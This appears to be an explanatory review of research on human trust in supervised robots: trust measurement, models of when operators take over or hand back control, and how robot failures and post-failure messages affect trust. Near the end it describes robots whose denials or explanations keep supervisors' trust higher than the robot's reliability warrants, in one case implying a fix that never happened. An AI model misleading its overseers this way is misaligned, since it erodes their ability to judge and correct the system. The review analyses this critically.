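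Takeovers, time in autonomy and checks don't show whether the supervisor chose well. In 2007 Amos Freedy, Ewart de Visser and Gershon Weltman proposed a measure called relative expected loss, which scores decisions to rely on or override a robot by their expected losses. The grocery experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues shows the advantage over counting takeovers. Letting the robot try is worth 2.79 points on average at a clear shelf and 1.25 points at an obstructed one, while interrupting is worth 0. If two supervisors each interrupt ten times, their takeover counts are the same, but the one who interrupts at clear shelves has made worse decisions, losing about 28 points compared with 12.5 for the one who interrupts at obstructed shelves.

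Relative expected loss, like Guo and colleagues' measure of AI reliance, does not penalise a supervisor for a sensible decision that happens to fail. But to use it, the researcher must know the robot's reliability and the value of each outcome, and even then cannot tell from a poor decision what attitude led to it.

### Signals from the body

Physiological measures could track trust continuously without asking the operator questions. Researchers have tried eye tracking, skin conductance, heart rate and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Wischnewski and colleagues found such measures in only a few of the 96 experiments they reviewed.

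Gaze is the easiest measure to connect with supervision. An eye tracker records where the supervisor looks and for how long. A researcher may interpret frequent looks at one robot as distrust, although the supervisor may be looking because the robot is in a difficult place or because nothing is happening on the other screens. Razin and Feigh describe research on air traffic control which found that monitoring and trust are not opposites. This makes sense because a supervisor can trust a robot and still check it when a failure would be serious.

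Alzahrani (2025), in *Measuring Human's Trust in Robots in Real-time During Human-Robot Interaction*, a doctoral thesis at Swansea University, recorded skin conductance, blood volume pulse, heart rate, skin temperature, and blink rate and duration. Skin conductance rises when people sweat slightly, which happens under any kind of stress or excitement. Heart rate and skin temperature differed between trust and distrust, and machine-learning models could use the signals to predict which state a person was in. Facial expressions and vocal features, such as pitch and speed, also helped to assess trust. A remote supervisor may spend most of her shift in silence, which would limit the use of vocal features.

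A system that monitors a supervisor's trust would have to work for people and tasks that were not in its training data. Alzahrani compared people who competed with a robot and people who collaborated with one, and improved predictions across the two settings with incremental transfer learning. This method takes a model trained in one setting and trains it further on data from another. It is a practical way to adapt a model, but because it needs data from the new setting, it doesn't show that a model trained on a game with a robot could work for drone supervision without retraining.

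High accuracy on people in the training data is also weak evidence that a model can detect distrust in a new supervisor. Suppose a researcher splits each participant's recordings between training and testing. If a participant with a naturally fast pulse also happens to distrust the robot, the model can learn to recognise that person and appear to recognise distrust. A fairer test leaves some people out of the training data entirely, and a harder one also changes the task.

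De Visser and colleagues recorded EEG signals while participants watched an algorithm do a task and judged how reliable it was. Two signals that appear after a person sees an error could distinguish between algorithms of high and low reliability. But these signals show that the brain has registered an error, which comes before any loss of trust. A supervisor may notice a mistake and forgive it because she knows the camera was dirty. She also has to be watching when the error happens for the signals to appear, and someone in charge of 43 vehicles usually won't be.

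### Scoring calibration

To score calibration with any of these measures, researchers also need the robot's reliability on the same scale. A trust rating of 6 out of 7, for example, would be too high for a robot that usually fails but reasonable for one that usually succeeds.

Wischnewski and colleagues found three approaches to measuring trust calibration. The most common is to compare people who use a reliable robot with people who use an unreliable one. If the first group trusts its robot more, the researchers conclude that trust is calibrated. This shows that people notice a difference, but both groups might still trust their robots far too much.

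The second approach calculates the correlation between trust and reliability across several conditions, which shows how closely one follows the other but still says nothing about its level. Suppose a robot succeeds 50% of the time at one site, 65% at a second and 80% at a third. Three supervisors, A, B and C, estimate its chances at each:

| Supervisor | Estimate at 50% site | At 65% site | At 80% site | Correlation | Average error | Average size of error |
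|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 85% | 100% | 1.00 | +20 points | 20 points |
| B | 60% | 65% | 70% | 1.00 | 0 | 6.7 points |
| C | 45% | 70% | 80% | 0.97 | 0 | 3.3 points |

Supervisors A and B both have perfect correlations, but A overtrusts the robot at every site, and B's estimates change too little from site to site, although her errors cancel out. Supervisor C has the lowest correlation but the most accurate estimates. Under the grocery scores, the robot should try if its chance of success is above 57%. Only C would make the right decision at all three sites. A and B would let the robot try at the first site, where trying loses half a point on average.

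The last two columns could be filled in only because the supervisors gave percentages. A score of 5 out of 7 on the Jian scale does not mean that someone expects the robot to succeed 71% of the time. Researchers who want to identify overtrust should therefore ask supervisors how likely they think the robot is to succeed at a particular task, and repeat the question as conditions change.

The third approach compares a person's behaviour with the best possible behaviour. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could delegate some to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability and the rewards for speed and accuracy to calculate how many images a participant should delegate. Delegating more than that (18, for example) might count as overtrust, and delegating fewer (10, for example) as undertrust. Of the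 three approaches, this is the closest to a supervisor's real decisions, but participants may have delegated more images just to save work.

All three approaches depend on knowing how reliable the robot is. In most of the 96 experiments, the researchers set the robot's reliability themselves, and none of the experiments took place in the field. Outside the laboratory, someone has to estimate reliability from a limited record. If a delivery robot has crossed a junction on 15 of 20 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 53% to 89%, so a supervisor who expects 60% and one who expects 85% might each be right. Estimating the rate to within about five percentage points would take nearly 300 attempts under similar conditions, and a software update in the meantime could make the earlier attempts irrelevant.

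## What makes a supervisor take control or hand it back?

Supervisors must decide whether to rely on a robot before they can watch it make 300 attempts. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Robot Reliability Changes in a Sequential Binary Task* (2024), people monitoring a simulated robot arm in virtual reality judged its reliability before they had seen enough evidence. Whether or not that judgement is right, a supervisor must then compare relying on the robot with doing the task herself.

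### Trust against self-confidence

John Lee and Neville Moray used their simulated pasteurization plant again in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1994). They proposed that operators generally use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control, and take over when the opposite is true. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and each person's bias accounted for about 61% to 87% of the variation in how much participants used the plant's three automatic controllers.

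This is roughly the threshold rule when steering takes no effort. Trust stands for the supervisor's estimate of p, the robot's chance of success, and self-confidence stands for her estimate of h, her own chance of success.

The rule leaves out effort and stakes. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes people clearing a table with a robot that could handle every object on it. Inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. Their trust was too low, but even someone with accurate trust has more reason to step in for a wine glass than for a plastic cup. The effort of doing a task by hand lowers the threshold below h, but lowers it less when a failure would be more serious.

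### Why people switch late

If supervisors followed Lee and Moray's rule exactly, they would switch the moment trust crossed self-confidence, and switch back whenever it crossed again. People tend to stay in the mode they are in. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the decision field theory to model operators' reliance on automation*, added this inertia. In their model, the supervisor has a preference for automation, P, which she updates at each step:

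P(n) = (1 − s) · P(n − 1) + s · [T(n) − C(n)]

T is her trust, C is her self-confidence, and s, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest comparison counts. She gives the task to the robot when P rises above a threshold θ and takes over when P falls below −θ. In between, she keeps the current mode. The full model adds random noise.

Suppose s is 0.3, θ is 0.1, and the supervisor's self-confidence stays at 0.6. The robot is working and her trust is 0.8, so P starts at 0.2. Then the robot begins to fail and her trust drops to 0.4. After she takes over, engineers fix the fault and her trust returns to 0.8.

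| Step | Trust minus self-confidence | Preference P | Who has control after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.2 | 0.200 | Robot |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.080 | Robot |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.004 | Robot |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.063 | Robot |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.104 | Supervisor |
| 5 | +0.2 | −0.013 | Supervisor |
| 6 | +0.2 | 0.051 | Supervisor |
| 7 | +0.2 | 0.096 | Supervisor |
| 8 | +0.2 | 0.127 | Robot |

Without inertia, she would have taken over at step 1 and handed control back at step 5. With inertia, she lets a robot she distrusts continue for three more steps, then drives for three steps although she trusts the robot more than herself. If her trust had recovered only to 0.7, P would have approached 0.1 without passing it. She would have kept steering by hand until random noise pushed her over the threshold, even though her trust exceeded her self-confidence the whole time.

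In Gao and Lee's model, a supervisor learns how well the robot performs while it has control, but learns mostly about her own skill while she steers. If she takes over after a failure, she stops collecting the evidence that could restore her trust, so it may recover only partly.

### A real robot on a slalom course

Munjal Desai, Holly Yanco, Aaron Steinfeld and their colleagues studied these choices by having participants drive a robot remotely. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports the first experiment, and *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) reports the second. A chapter by Yanco, Desai, Jill Drury and Steinfeld in *Robust Intelligence and Trust in Autonomous Systems* (edited by Mittu, Sofge and colleagues, 2016) describes the set-up the experiments shared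 and the rest of the series.

The course was a stretch of hallway about 18 metres long and 2.4 metres wide with five boxes along it. The gap beside each box was only about 20 centimetres wider than the robot. Labels on the boxes showed the driver whether to go left, go right or make a U-turn. A run covered about 61 metres, which takes eight and a half minutes at the robot's top speed of 0.12 metres per second. Participants also had to find four "victims", which were labels on the walls, and do a secondary task, which at first was watching gauges for temperature and carbon dioxide.

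Participants could switch between two modes as often as they liked. In the fully autonomous mode, their steering had no effect. In the robot-assisted mode, a form of shared control, they did much of the steering and could easily override the robot. Top speed was the same in both modes, and the screen showed the robot's planned direction.

The researchers told participants that the robot read a barcode on each box and might misread it. In fact, it followed a stored route, so the researchers could make it pass a box on the wrong side at chosen points. Each participant made five runs. The robot was reliable throughout the first run and one of the other four. In the remaining three, it became unreliable early, in the middle or late, each time for about a third of the course. The order of the last four runs varied. Participants could earn up to $30, of which $20 depended on performance and speed.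 They lost 20 points out of 100 for every box passed on the wrong side, whichever mode they were using. The best strategy was to use full autonomy most of the time and switch out of it when the robot became unreliable.

Drops in reliability affected participants' trust, how often and when they switched modes, and how they rated their own performance. Kaniarasu and colleagues counted 181 switches in runs with a drop in the middle, 125 with an early drop and 94 with a late one. Many switches did not follow a warning. Some of these were presumably returns to the previous mode. Others may have been good supervision, because participants could compare the label with what the screen showed the robot had "read" and step in before the mistake.

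Participants' trust was more closely related to their own actions than to the robot's performance. This is a problem for Lee and Moray's rule, which treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities. In the assisted mode, a driver who scrapes a box may not know whether her steering or the robot's caused it, and may lower her opinion of both. Trust ratings from such an experiment therefore partly reflect how well participants think they did.

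In the 2013 experiment, participants reported every 25 seconds whether their trust had increased, decreased or stayed the same. An early drop in reliability reduced trust at once and slowed its recovery for the rest of the run. Because trust itself had inertia, a supervisor's decision can lag behind the robot's behaviour twice, first while her trust changes and again while she decides to switch. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) summarises a similar asymmetry in the 2012 experiment, where participants took longer to return to autonomy once the robot had recovered than they had taken to leave it.

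### Better decisions without more trust

In the second experiment, 12 people drove without an indicator of the robot's confidence and 16 drove with one. Those with the indicator chose better between the modes, hit fewer objects, made fewer wrong turns and finished sooner. They also switched more often and reported a higher workload, but they did not trust the robot more. The chapter in Mittu and colleagues' book gives two possible reasons for this. The indicator did not show why the robot was making mistakes, and the information it added was mostly negative, since at best it showed the robot working as intended.

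An age difference between the groups weakens this comparison. According to Yanco's slides, participants without feedback averaged 37 years old and those with feedback averaged 22. The same research group found that older participants switched modes less, so age may account for some of the extra switching. Age is less likely to explain why trust stayed the same while performance improved. A supervisor who knows when to doubt a robot can make better decisions about it even if her overall trust does not change.

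Two other experiments in the series changed how hard it was to drive. When the researchers altered the interface so that participants knew less about the robot's surroundings, participants used full autonomy more and trusted the robot more, although it was no more reliable. Lee and Moray's rule explains the greater reliance, since people who can barely see where they are going should have less confidence in their own steering. The higher trust is harder to explain, but the researchers suggest that it came from relying on the robot for a task that was difficult by hand. A poor video link could therefore make a remote supervisor rely more on the robot when she is least able to notice its mistakes.

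When the researchers made driving easier, participants chose between the modes better, perhaps because they could pay more attention to the robot. The researchers had expected them to drive more themselves. In *Trust During Robot-Assisted Navigation* (Mason, Nagabandi and colleagues, 2013), 12 people steered a small robot through a maze taped on the floor while it displayed directions, which a hidden experimenter supplied. The maze was easy enough to solve without help, yet participants ignored only 38 of 514 directions. This figure understates disagreement, because the directions adapted whenever someone left the suggested path. Still, some people probably followed the robot to avoid the effort of planning a route. A self-confident supervisor takes over only if she thinks the work is worth doing herself.

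### Novices step in early

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied how experience affects when operators take over. They had 27 people supervise a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. Eleven were novices, eleven had moderate experience with AI and robotics, and five had substantial experience. Everyone watched the same recorded behaviour, in which the robot eventually got stuck or chose a poor route. Participants could step in once per run by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. This ended the run, and the researchers later simulated what the robot would have done next.

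Novices intervened earlier than the other two groups. They tended to react to visible signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or coming close to a wall. More experienced people often gave the robot time. One participant with moderate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes solved the problem in that time. An experienced participant stepped in to save time, but later thought the robot might have corrected itself.

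The novices' help was also less useful. After an experienced or intermediate participant intervened, the robot explored more of the tunnels than it did alone, but after a novice intervened, the difference was not significant. In one scenario, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made only one serious mistake there, near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and few participants noticed.

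Jiang and colleagues did not measure trust, so the novices' early interventions don't show that they distrusted the robot. A novice may trust the robot and still mistake a pause for a breakdown, or step in early because she thinks the experiment is about intervening. Self-confidence doesn't explain the timing. Among the 19 participants who rated their confidence in their interventions, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8 and intermediates 4.2. Experienced participants were about as confident as novices, but they waited longer and had a better idea of which problems the robot could solve.

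The timing result itself also warrants caution. Five experienced participants are too few to represent experienced supervisors in general. With only one intervention per run, a novice could not see the effect of her waypoint and try again, as she could in a real mission. The statistical test also seems to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

Jiang and colleagues report an effect of expertise (F(2, 96) = 5.35, p = 0.006). F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, and 96 is the degrees of freedom for estimating that variation. The 27 people did four runs each, which gave 108 observations. Subtracting the 12 combinations of group and scenario leaves 96, which suggests that the analysis treated every run as independent. But someone who steps in early in one tunnel will probably do so in the next. A test that compares people rather than runs would have only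 24 degrees of freedom. A rough calculation suggests that a correlation of about 0.2 between a person's four timings would make the result non-significant at the 5% level. The pattern is believable, but a larger study needs to confirm it.

### When the robot can take control too

In the studies so far, only the human decided when to switch. Chiou and colleagues compared this "human-initiative" control with mixed-initiative control, in which the robot can also switch. Twenty people, ten in each group, drove a simulated robot to a victim and back five times. They could steer with a joypad or click on a destination and let the robot drive there. For 30 seconds in each trial, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor to make its autonomous driving worse. For another 30 seconds, participants compared pairs of rotated shapes, which made it harder for them to steer.

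The mixed-initiative software compared the robot's actual speed with the speed expected from an ideal planner. When the gap indicated poor progress, the software could switch modes, whoever was driving, so a supervisor busy with the shapes did not have to decide to hand over control.

In the mixed-initiative group, average trust rose from 4.6 out of 5 after the first trial to 4.9 after the last. Participants' self-confidence rose from 3.75 to 4.5, and their sense that they and the robot understood each other, which Chiou and colleagues call shared understanding, rose from 4.15 to 4.8. All three increases were statistically significant. The ratings also rose with human-initiative control, including trust from 4.35 to 4.55, but not significantly. The increases in trust were similar (0.3 and 0.2 points), both groups were small and the ratings had little room to rise, so these results do not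 show that mixed initiative builds trust faster.

In the mixed-initiative group, participants who reported more shared understanding switched modes less (a correlation of −0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). Neither trust nor shared understanding was related to how long they spent in autonomy. These correlations come from ten people. The researchers compared three ratings with six outcomes, so about one of the 18 correlations in each group could be significant by chance.

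Chiou and colleagues also measured locus of control, a personality trait that describes how far people believe that events in their lives depend on their own actions (an internal locus) rather than on luck or other people (an external locus). With human-initiative control, participants with a more internal locus trusted the robot less (−0.67), perhaps because they felt solely responsible for the result, but they did not use autonomy significantly less. Under mixed initiative, locus of control had no such relationship with trust. All 20 participants had average or high scores for internal control, so the experiment cannot show how someone with a strongly external locus would behave.

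### Handing control back

Taking control and giving it back can depend on different cues. In *The Role of Rejection within the Trust Calibration Process* (Nguyen, Fidock and Ditchburn, 2018), 11 people searched a simulated island for supply drops while monitoring the vehicle that carried them. They believed a robot was driving, but the driver was a hidden person trained to drive like one. At 12 places on the route, an obstacle or rough ground made the vehicle stop or veer off course. Participants then decided whether to steer it by hand and when to return control.

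In interviews, participants said they took over mainly because of the vehicle's speed and how serious the obstruction was. Before handing control back, they looked for a straight road and remembered when the robot had refused control before. It could refuse, for instance, if the vehicle had not fully cleared the obstacle. One participant described learning from these refusals: "I kept driving until it was a straight road".

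Most rejections came between 5 and 20 minutes into a session of about 40 minutes. Participants who had many rejections in this period kept manual control for longer and were still guessing in the later stages what the robot could handle. They took a rejection as evidence about the robot's ability, although it might only have meant that they had asked too soon. Most wanted the display to give a reason for each rejection.

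The study involved 11 people and had a human play the robot, so it is better suited to suggesting explanations than to testing them. But it identifies a reason for late handbacks that Gao and Lee's model does not include. The supervisor may already want the robot to drive but be unable to make it accept control.

### Findings that recur

Neither the slalom experiment, reported in a chapter of Mittu and colleagues' book, nor Chiou and colleagues' mixed-initiative experiment found a direct correlation between trust and how participants divided control. The chapter contrasts this with earlier research on automation, where such a link was usual. However, both experiments may have missed a real relationship. The slalom course was designed to make people rely on autonomy. Chiou and colleagues' participants used autonomy for more than three-quarters of the time on average, and nearly all of them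 trusted the robot. If almost everyone trusts and uses a robot, small differences in trust are unlikely to affect behaviour.

Supervisors who know the robot better also tend to intervene less often or later. This was true of the experienced supervisors in the tunnels and of the mixed-initiative participants who reported more shared understanding. On the slalom course, people familiar with robots switched modes less and chose between them better. But they also trusted the robot less than other participants and reported a higher workload, perhaps because they watched it more closely. A supervisor may therefore rarely take over because they know when the robot needs help, even if they don't trust it much. Supervisors who step in at the first pause may not know that the robot can recover.

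## How do robot failures change trust, and what restores it?

Of the factors researchers had measured by 2011, a robot's performance was the most closely linked to how much people trusted it. In *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011) gathered 29 studies published between 1996 and 2010. Ten had usable correlations between trust and other factors, and eleven had usable experimental comparisons.

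| Group of factors | Examples | Average correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Robot performance | Reliability, failure rate, false alarms | 0.34 |
| Robot, all factors | Performance, plus attributes such as human likeness | 0.24 |
| Environment | Team and task | 0.11 |
| Human | Ability and personality | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.34 means that performance accounts for about 12% of the variation in trust. The confidence intervals for human and environmental factors included zero, so either might have no link with trust. In the experiments, changing a factor shifted trust by 0.71 standard deviations on average, which by convention is a medium to large effect. Hancock and colleagues warn that some of these figures rest on few studies and may change.

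*Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), by Peter Hancock and new co-authors, extended the analysis and found significant factors in all three categories. According to a summary in *Extended Interviews with Stroke Patients Over a Long-Term Rehabilitation*, robot factors still mattered more than human factors, but human factors such as satisfaction with the interaction now had a significant effect. However, satisfaction may be an effect of trust rather than a cause.

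### Failures the supervisor expects

Xu studied what one failure does to one supervisor, which these averages do not show. Thirty people from McGill University's computer science school supervised a simulated drone as it followed roads across farmland. In each run, which lasted less than a minute, the drone flew along a straight road to a junction, where it had to turn in a given direction. Participants knew that the software could follow a road but could not choose between two. They could take over with the mouse at any time, and they rated their trust before and after each run.

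The software worked well throughout one run. In each of the other three, Xu made it bad at recognising the road for 10 seconds, either at the start, partway along the first road or at the junction. On average, trust rose after the run without a failure and fell after a failure at the start or partway along the road. Trust rose slightly after a failure at the junction, and the change did not differ significantly from the change in the run without a failure.

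Xu concludes that participants did not blame the software for a limitation they knew about. But they had to steer at the junction anyway, so some may not have noticed that the software was doing badly.

The failure partway along the road seemed to reduce trust more than the one at the start, but the difference was not significant. In the much longer runs on the slalom course, early drops in reliability slowed the recovery of trust.

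Xu then looked for what best predicted the changes in trust, starting with 52 possible influences and keeping 22. Thirteen of the 22 came from participants' answers about themselves or about the experiment as a whole, such as their age, their driving experience and how demanding they found the work. Together, these thirteen explained more of the changes in trust than anything measured during the flights, which surprised Xu.

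That result is doubtful, because 13 facts about each of only 30 people can fit many of the differences between them by chance. By a rough calculation from Xu's test statistics, the scenario accounts for about 23% of the variation in trust changes, and lasting differences between participants account for about 19%. Both clearly mattered, and the drone's behavior mattered at least as much as the differences between participants.

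### Slips, freezes and wrong choices

People may forgive a robot more readily for smoothly doing the wrong thing than for fumbling the right one. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 online participants videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. They classified the failures using psychologist James Reason's three types of human error: slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is right but its execution fails. In a lapse, the plan is lost partway through. The videos showed this as the arm freezing for 15 seconds and then stopping without finishing the task. In a mistake, the plan is wrong.

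Before each video, participants staked $2 of their $10 payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. Someone who prefers the robot to the coin presumably gives it at least a 50% chance of succeeding. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot) and measured how much it changed after the first video. Each average below comes from about 30 people.

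| First video | Robot left the task undone | Robot then completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: the closed gripper pushed the bottle | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Lapse: the arm froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |
| No failure | – | +1.31 |

The ranking of failures is uncertain. A test for any difference among the five unfinished tasks gave p = 0.034, which rose to 0.068 after correction for running three tests. The thermos result also partly reflects a misunderstanding, since 42% of the people who judged that failure thought the robot had succeeded.

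Participants seem to have given the robot some credit for skilled movement. One who saw the stapler go into the bin wrote, "I know it is capable but not sure overall." This leniency could be a problem in remote work, because a supervisor is less likely to notice an arm neatly shelving the wrong product than one dropping a can, though both are failures.

When the robot then completed the task in the same video, the researchers detected no difference between the kinds of failure, or between failing first and not failing. All participants then watched two more successful attempts. In a final question with no money at stake, 310 of the 326 participants preferred the robot to the coin with a confidence of at least 3.

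People whose first video had ended in failure still scored lower at that point (3.88, compared with 4.58 for the rest). This need not mean that they held the failure against the robot, because they had also seen one fewer success. A simple rule for estimating a success rate from a short record, (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2), gives 60% after two successes in three attempts and 80% after three in three.

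Confidence may even have returned too quickly. A robot that succeeds only 75% of the time will succeed twice in a row 56% of the time. To prefer the robot to a coin flip, an operator need only believe its chance of success is just over 50%, whereas the hospital scores required 87%.

Violette and colleagues point out that their participants could only watch. If a supervisor stops the arm when it reaches for a stapler, she never finds out whether it would have gone on to put the bottle in the bin. She therefore misses evidence that could restore her trust, as in Gao and Lee's model.

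### When the robot notices its own failure

A freeze did much less harm in an experiment where the robot carried on afterwards. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people each solve six shape puzzles with a robot at the same table. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and moved as if it had picked up the piece.

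Participants who saw all three failures rated the freeze as the least severe. One explained that "the robot just needed more time; it finished the task". The arm in Violette and colleagues' video froze for just as long but never finished, which probably explains why that freeze lowered confidence so much. A remote supervisor who sees an arm stop has to decide what to do before she knows whether it will finish the task.

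The researchers also varied how the robot reacted to its failures, and each participant saw three reactions:

- With no awareness, it continued without comment.
- With partial awareness, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the participant to fix anything that needed fixing.
- With full awareness, it named the fault and apologised. It also corrected a misplaced piece or a failed grasp itself.

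Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the flawless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. When the robot had misplaced a piece or failed to grasp one, people trusted it more if it showed partial or full awareness of the failure than if it stayed silent, with no significant difference between partial and full awareness. After a freeze, showing awareness made no significant difference to trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues suggest that announcing a freeze can reduce trust, but their statistical tests do not show this.

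Both spoken reactions included an apology, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of apologizing from the effect of the robot showing that it was aware of its failure. Still, a request for help restored trust about as well as an automatic correction, perhaps because people then knew what to do. When the robot stayed silent, one participant was "unsure whether to help or not". Another thought the misplaced piece meant they had misread the puzzle. A silent failure can therefore lower a supervisor's self-confidence as well as her trust in the robot, and under Lee and Moray's rule she would then be less likely to take over.

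Eighteen participants saw the same failure three times, while the other 36 saw three different failures. After the second failure, people who had seen two different kinds considered the robot less intelligent, perhaps because its problems seemed more widespread. This difference had disappeared by the third failure, and trust never differed significantly between the groups.

Trust after a failure depended on how serious the previous failure had been. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that a serious failure damages trust most when it follows a mild one. That claim requires an interaction between the severity of the current and previous failures, but the test for one was not significant (p = 0.19).

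A robot can acknowledge a failure only if its software detects one, and sometimes nothing has malfunctioned. Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, distinguish four kinds of failure:

- In a system failure, the robot does not do what its designers built it to do.
- In a design failure, it does, but they should have built it differently. The Los Angeles sidewalk robot that kept getting in the way of a mobility scooter is an example, if the company's account is right.
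- In an expectation failure, the robot acts correctly but the user expected something else.
- In a user failure, the user does something wrong.

The researchers match remedies to these causes, such as fixing the fault after a system failure and training the user after an expectation failure. They also suggest apologising after system, design and expectation failures. But an apology seems unwise when a supervised robot has behaved correctly. If a driverless car apologises for stopping at a school bus, its remote staff may be more inclined to overrule it next time.

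### What the robot says after a failed delivery

In the hospital experiment by Mangalindan and colleagues, the robot sent a message after every failed delivery. The researchers recruited 19 people online and excluded three who did not seem to take the task seriously, leaving 16. Each participant made 60 delivery decisions and also counted coloured shapes, to represent sorting medicine. The robot succeeded 75% of the time, whether it had to visit one room or several.

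There were four kinds of message. A short explanation gave a cause, such as confused room numbers. A long explanation also described a remedy, for example that a smudge on the cameras had caused the mistake and a staff member had since cleaned the lens. The third was an apology with a promise that the failure would not happen again. The fourth was a denial, which blamed incorrect room information or nobody being there to receive the delivery.

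The researchers inferred trust from people's choices, using a model in which trust is either high or low and can change after each delivery. They estimated these probabilities:

| What happened | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Robot failed, denial | 0.88 | 0 |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 0.83 | 0 |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 0.74 | 0.10 |
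| Robot failed, apology and promise | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Participant steered by hand | 0.14 | 0 |

Denial was best at keeping trust high, but it never restored trust that was already low. Only the long explanation had a noticeable chance of restoring it, and it worked half as often as a successful delivery. Participants with high trust nearly always sent the robot, so a decision to steer suggests that their trust was already falling. The last row therefore probably does not mean that steering destroys trust.

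These estimates rest on little data, and the paper gives no margins of error for them. The 16 participants made 960 decisions in total. Even if they had sent the robot every time, it would have failed about 240 times, or 60 times per message if the messages were equally common. Those failures were also split between times of high and low trust, so the 0.10 for long explanations represents at most six recoveries, and the 0.04 for apologies at most two or three.

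The experiment also had no condition in which the robot failed and sent no message, so its results can rank the four messages but can't show that any of them is better than no message.

Each delivery involved a robot with a new name, so participants never met one that had broken its promise to them. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to improve and then failed again lost more trust than one that had said nothing. A supervisor who works with the same robot every day would see whether it kept its promises.

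Other research does not settle which message works best. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite one experiment in which a promise raised trust more than an explanation did, and another in which explanations worked better with an apology. The best time to apologise is also unclear. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, cite a review that found apologies tend to work better soon after the failure. But Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a simulated emergency in which an apology restored trust when it came just before the person's next decision, but not when it came immediately after the failure.

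### When repair makes decisions worse

The robot in the hospital kept failing a quarter of its deliveries, whichever message participants received. Sending it earned an average of 12.5 points, compared with 30 for steering it, so any message that persuaded participants to keep sending it lowered their expected score.

The researchers' estimates allow a rough calculation of how much. Take deliveries to a single room, where participants sent the robot every time when their trust was high and 51% of the time when it was low. With denials, the chance of losing high trust on any delivery is 0.25 × 0.12, or 0.03. The chance of moving from low trust to high is 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or 0.08. In the long run, trust is then high for 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.03) of deliveries, or about 73%. The same method gives the other rows:

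| Message after every failure | Deliveries with high trust | Average points per delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 73% | 14.8 |
| Short explanation | 65% | 15.5 |
| Long explanation | 59% | 16.0 |
| Apology and promise | 51% | 16.7 |

The messages that more often keep trust high lead to lower scores. The exact figures are uncertain, but the direction follows from the payoffs, since people who trust the robot more send it more often. The long explanation restores low trust more often than the short one but preserves high trust less often, and the net result is less trust overall.

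A participant who valued the time saved by sending the robot might accept the lower score. But the messages could also mislead her about the robot's reliability, since a long explanation implied that someone had fixed the problem while the success rate stayed at 75%. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against using denials to deceive people or shift blame from a robot that is at fault. Tolmeijer and colleagues cite research in which trust damaged by deception never fully recovered.

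A robot that truthfully denies blame for a failure can still leave its supervisor with too much trust. If the hospital keeps giving robots the wrong room numbers, deliveries will keep failing even though no robot is to blame. To decide whether to send a robot, the supervisor needs to know how likely the medicine is to arrive, and who caused past failures matters only if it changes that probability.

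Trust repair helps when a failure has pushed trust in the robot below what its reliability justifies. The grocery robot succeeded 97% of the time at clear shelves, so it would fail there about once in 33 attempts. A supervisor who reacted to one such failure by interrupting every later attempt at a clear shelf would lose an average of 2.79 points each time. Truthfully telling the supervisor that the fault was rare could prevent this.

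### Enough trust for the task

Webb and Hunt propose that human-robot teams should aim for "good enough" trust, an approach they call trust satisficing. The amount of trust a team needs depends on the task and can change during a mission. A slow rover mapping an empty building needs little, while a drone flying near civilians needs much more. When trust and the task do not match, Webb and Hunt describe three possible responses:

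- The team can raise trust by repairing it or building it up.
- It can dampen trust if the robot's capabilities are becoming a poor match for the task.
- It can reduce the trust required, by giving a human more control of the robot.

The third response suits the hospital well because no honest message can make the robot reliable enough to be worth sending. A worker could steer it instead, or the hospital could make its failures less harmful, for example by having someone check each delivery in time to prevent a missed dose.

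Webb and Hunt present their framework as an outline, and its central idea has a weakness, which is that a team can trust a robot enough to proceed when the robot is not reliable enough. In the hospital, a denial would help keep trust high enough for participants to send the robot, and they would score less as a result. Webb and Hunt's option of dampening trust guards against this only if someone compares the robot's actual reliability with what the task demands, because measuring the supervisor's trust does not show whether the robot is good enough.

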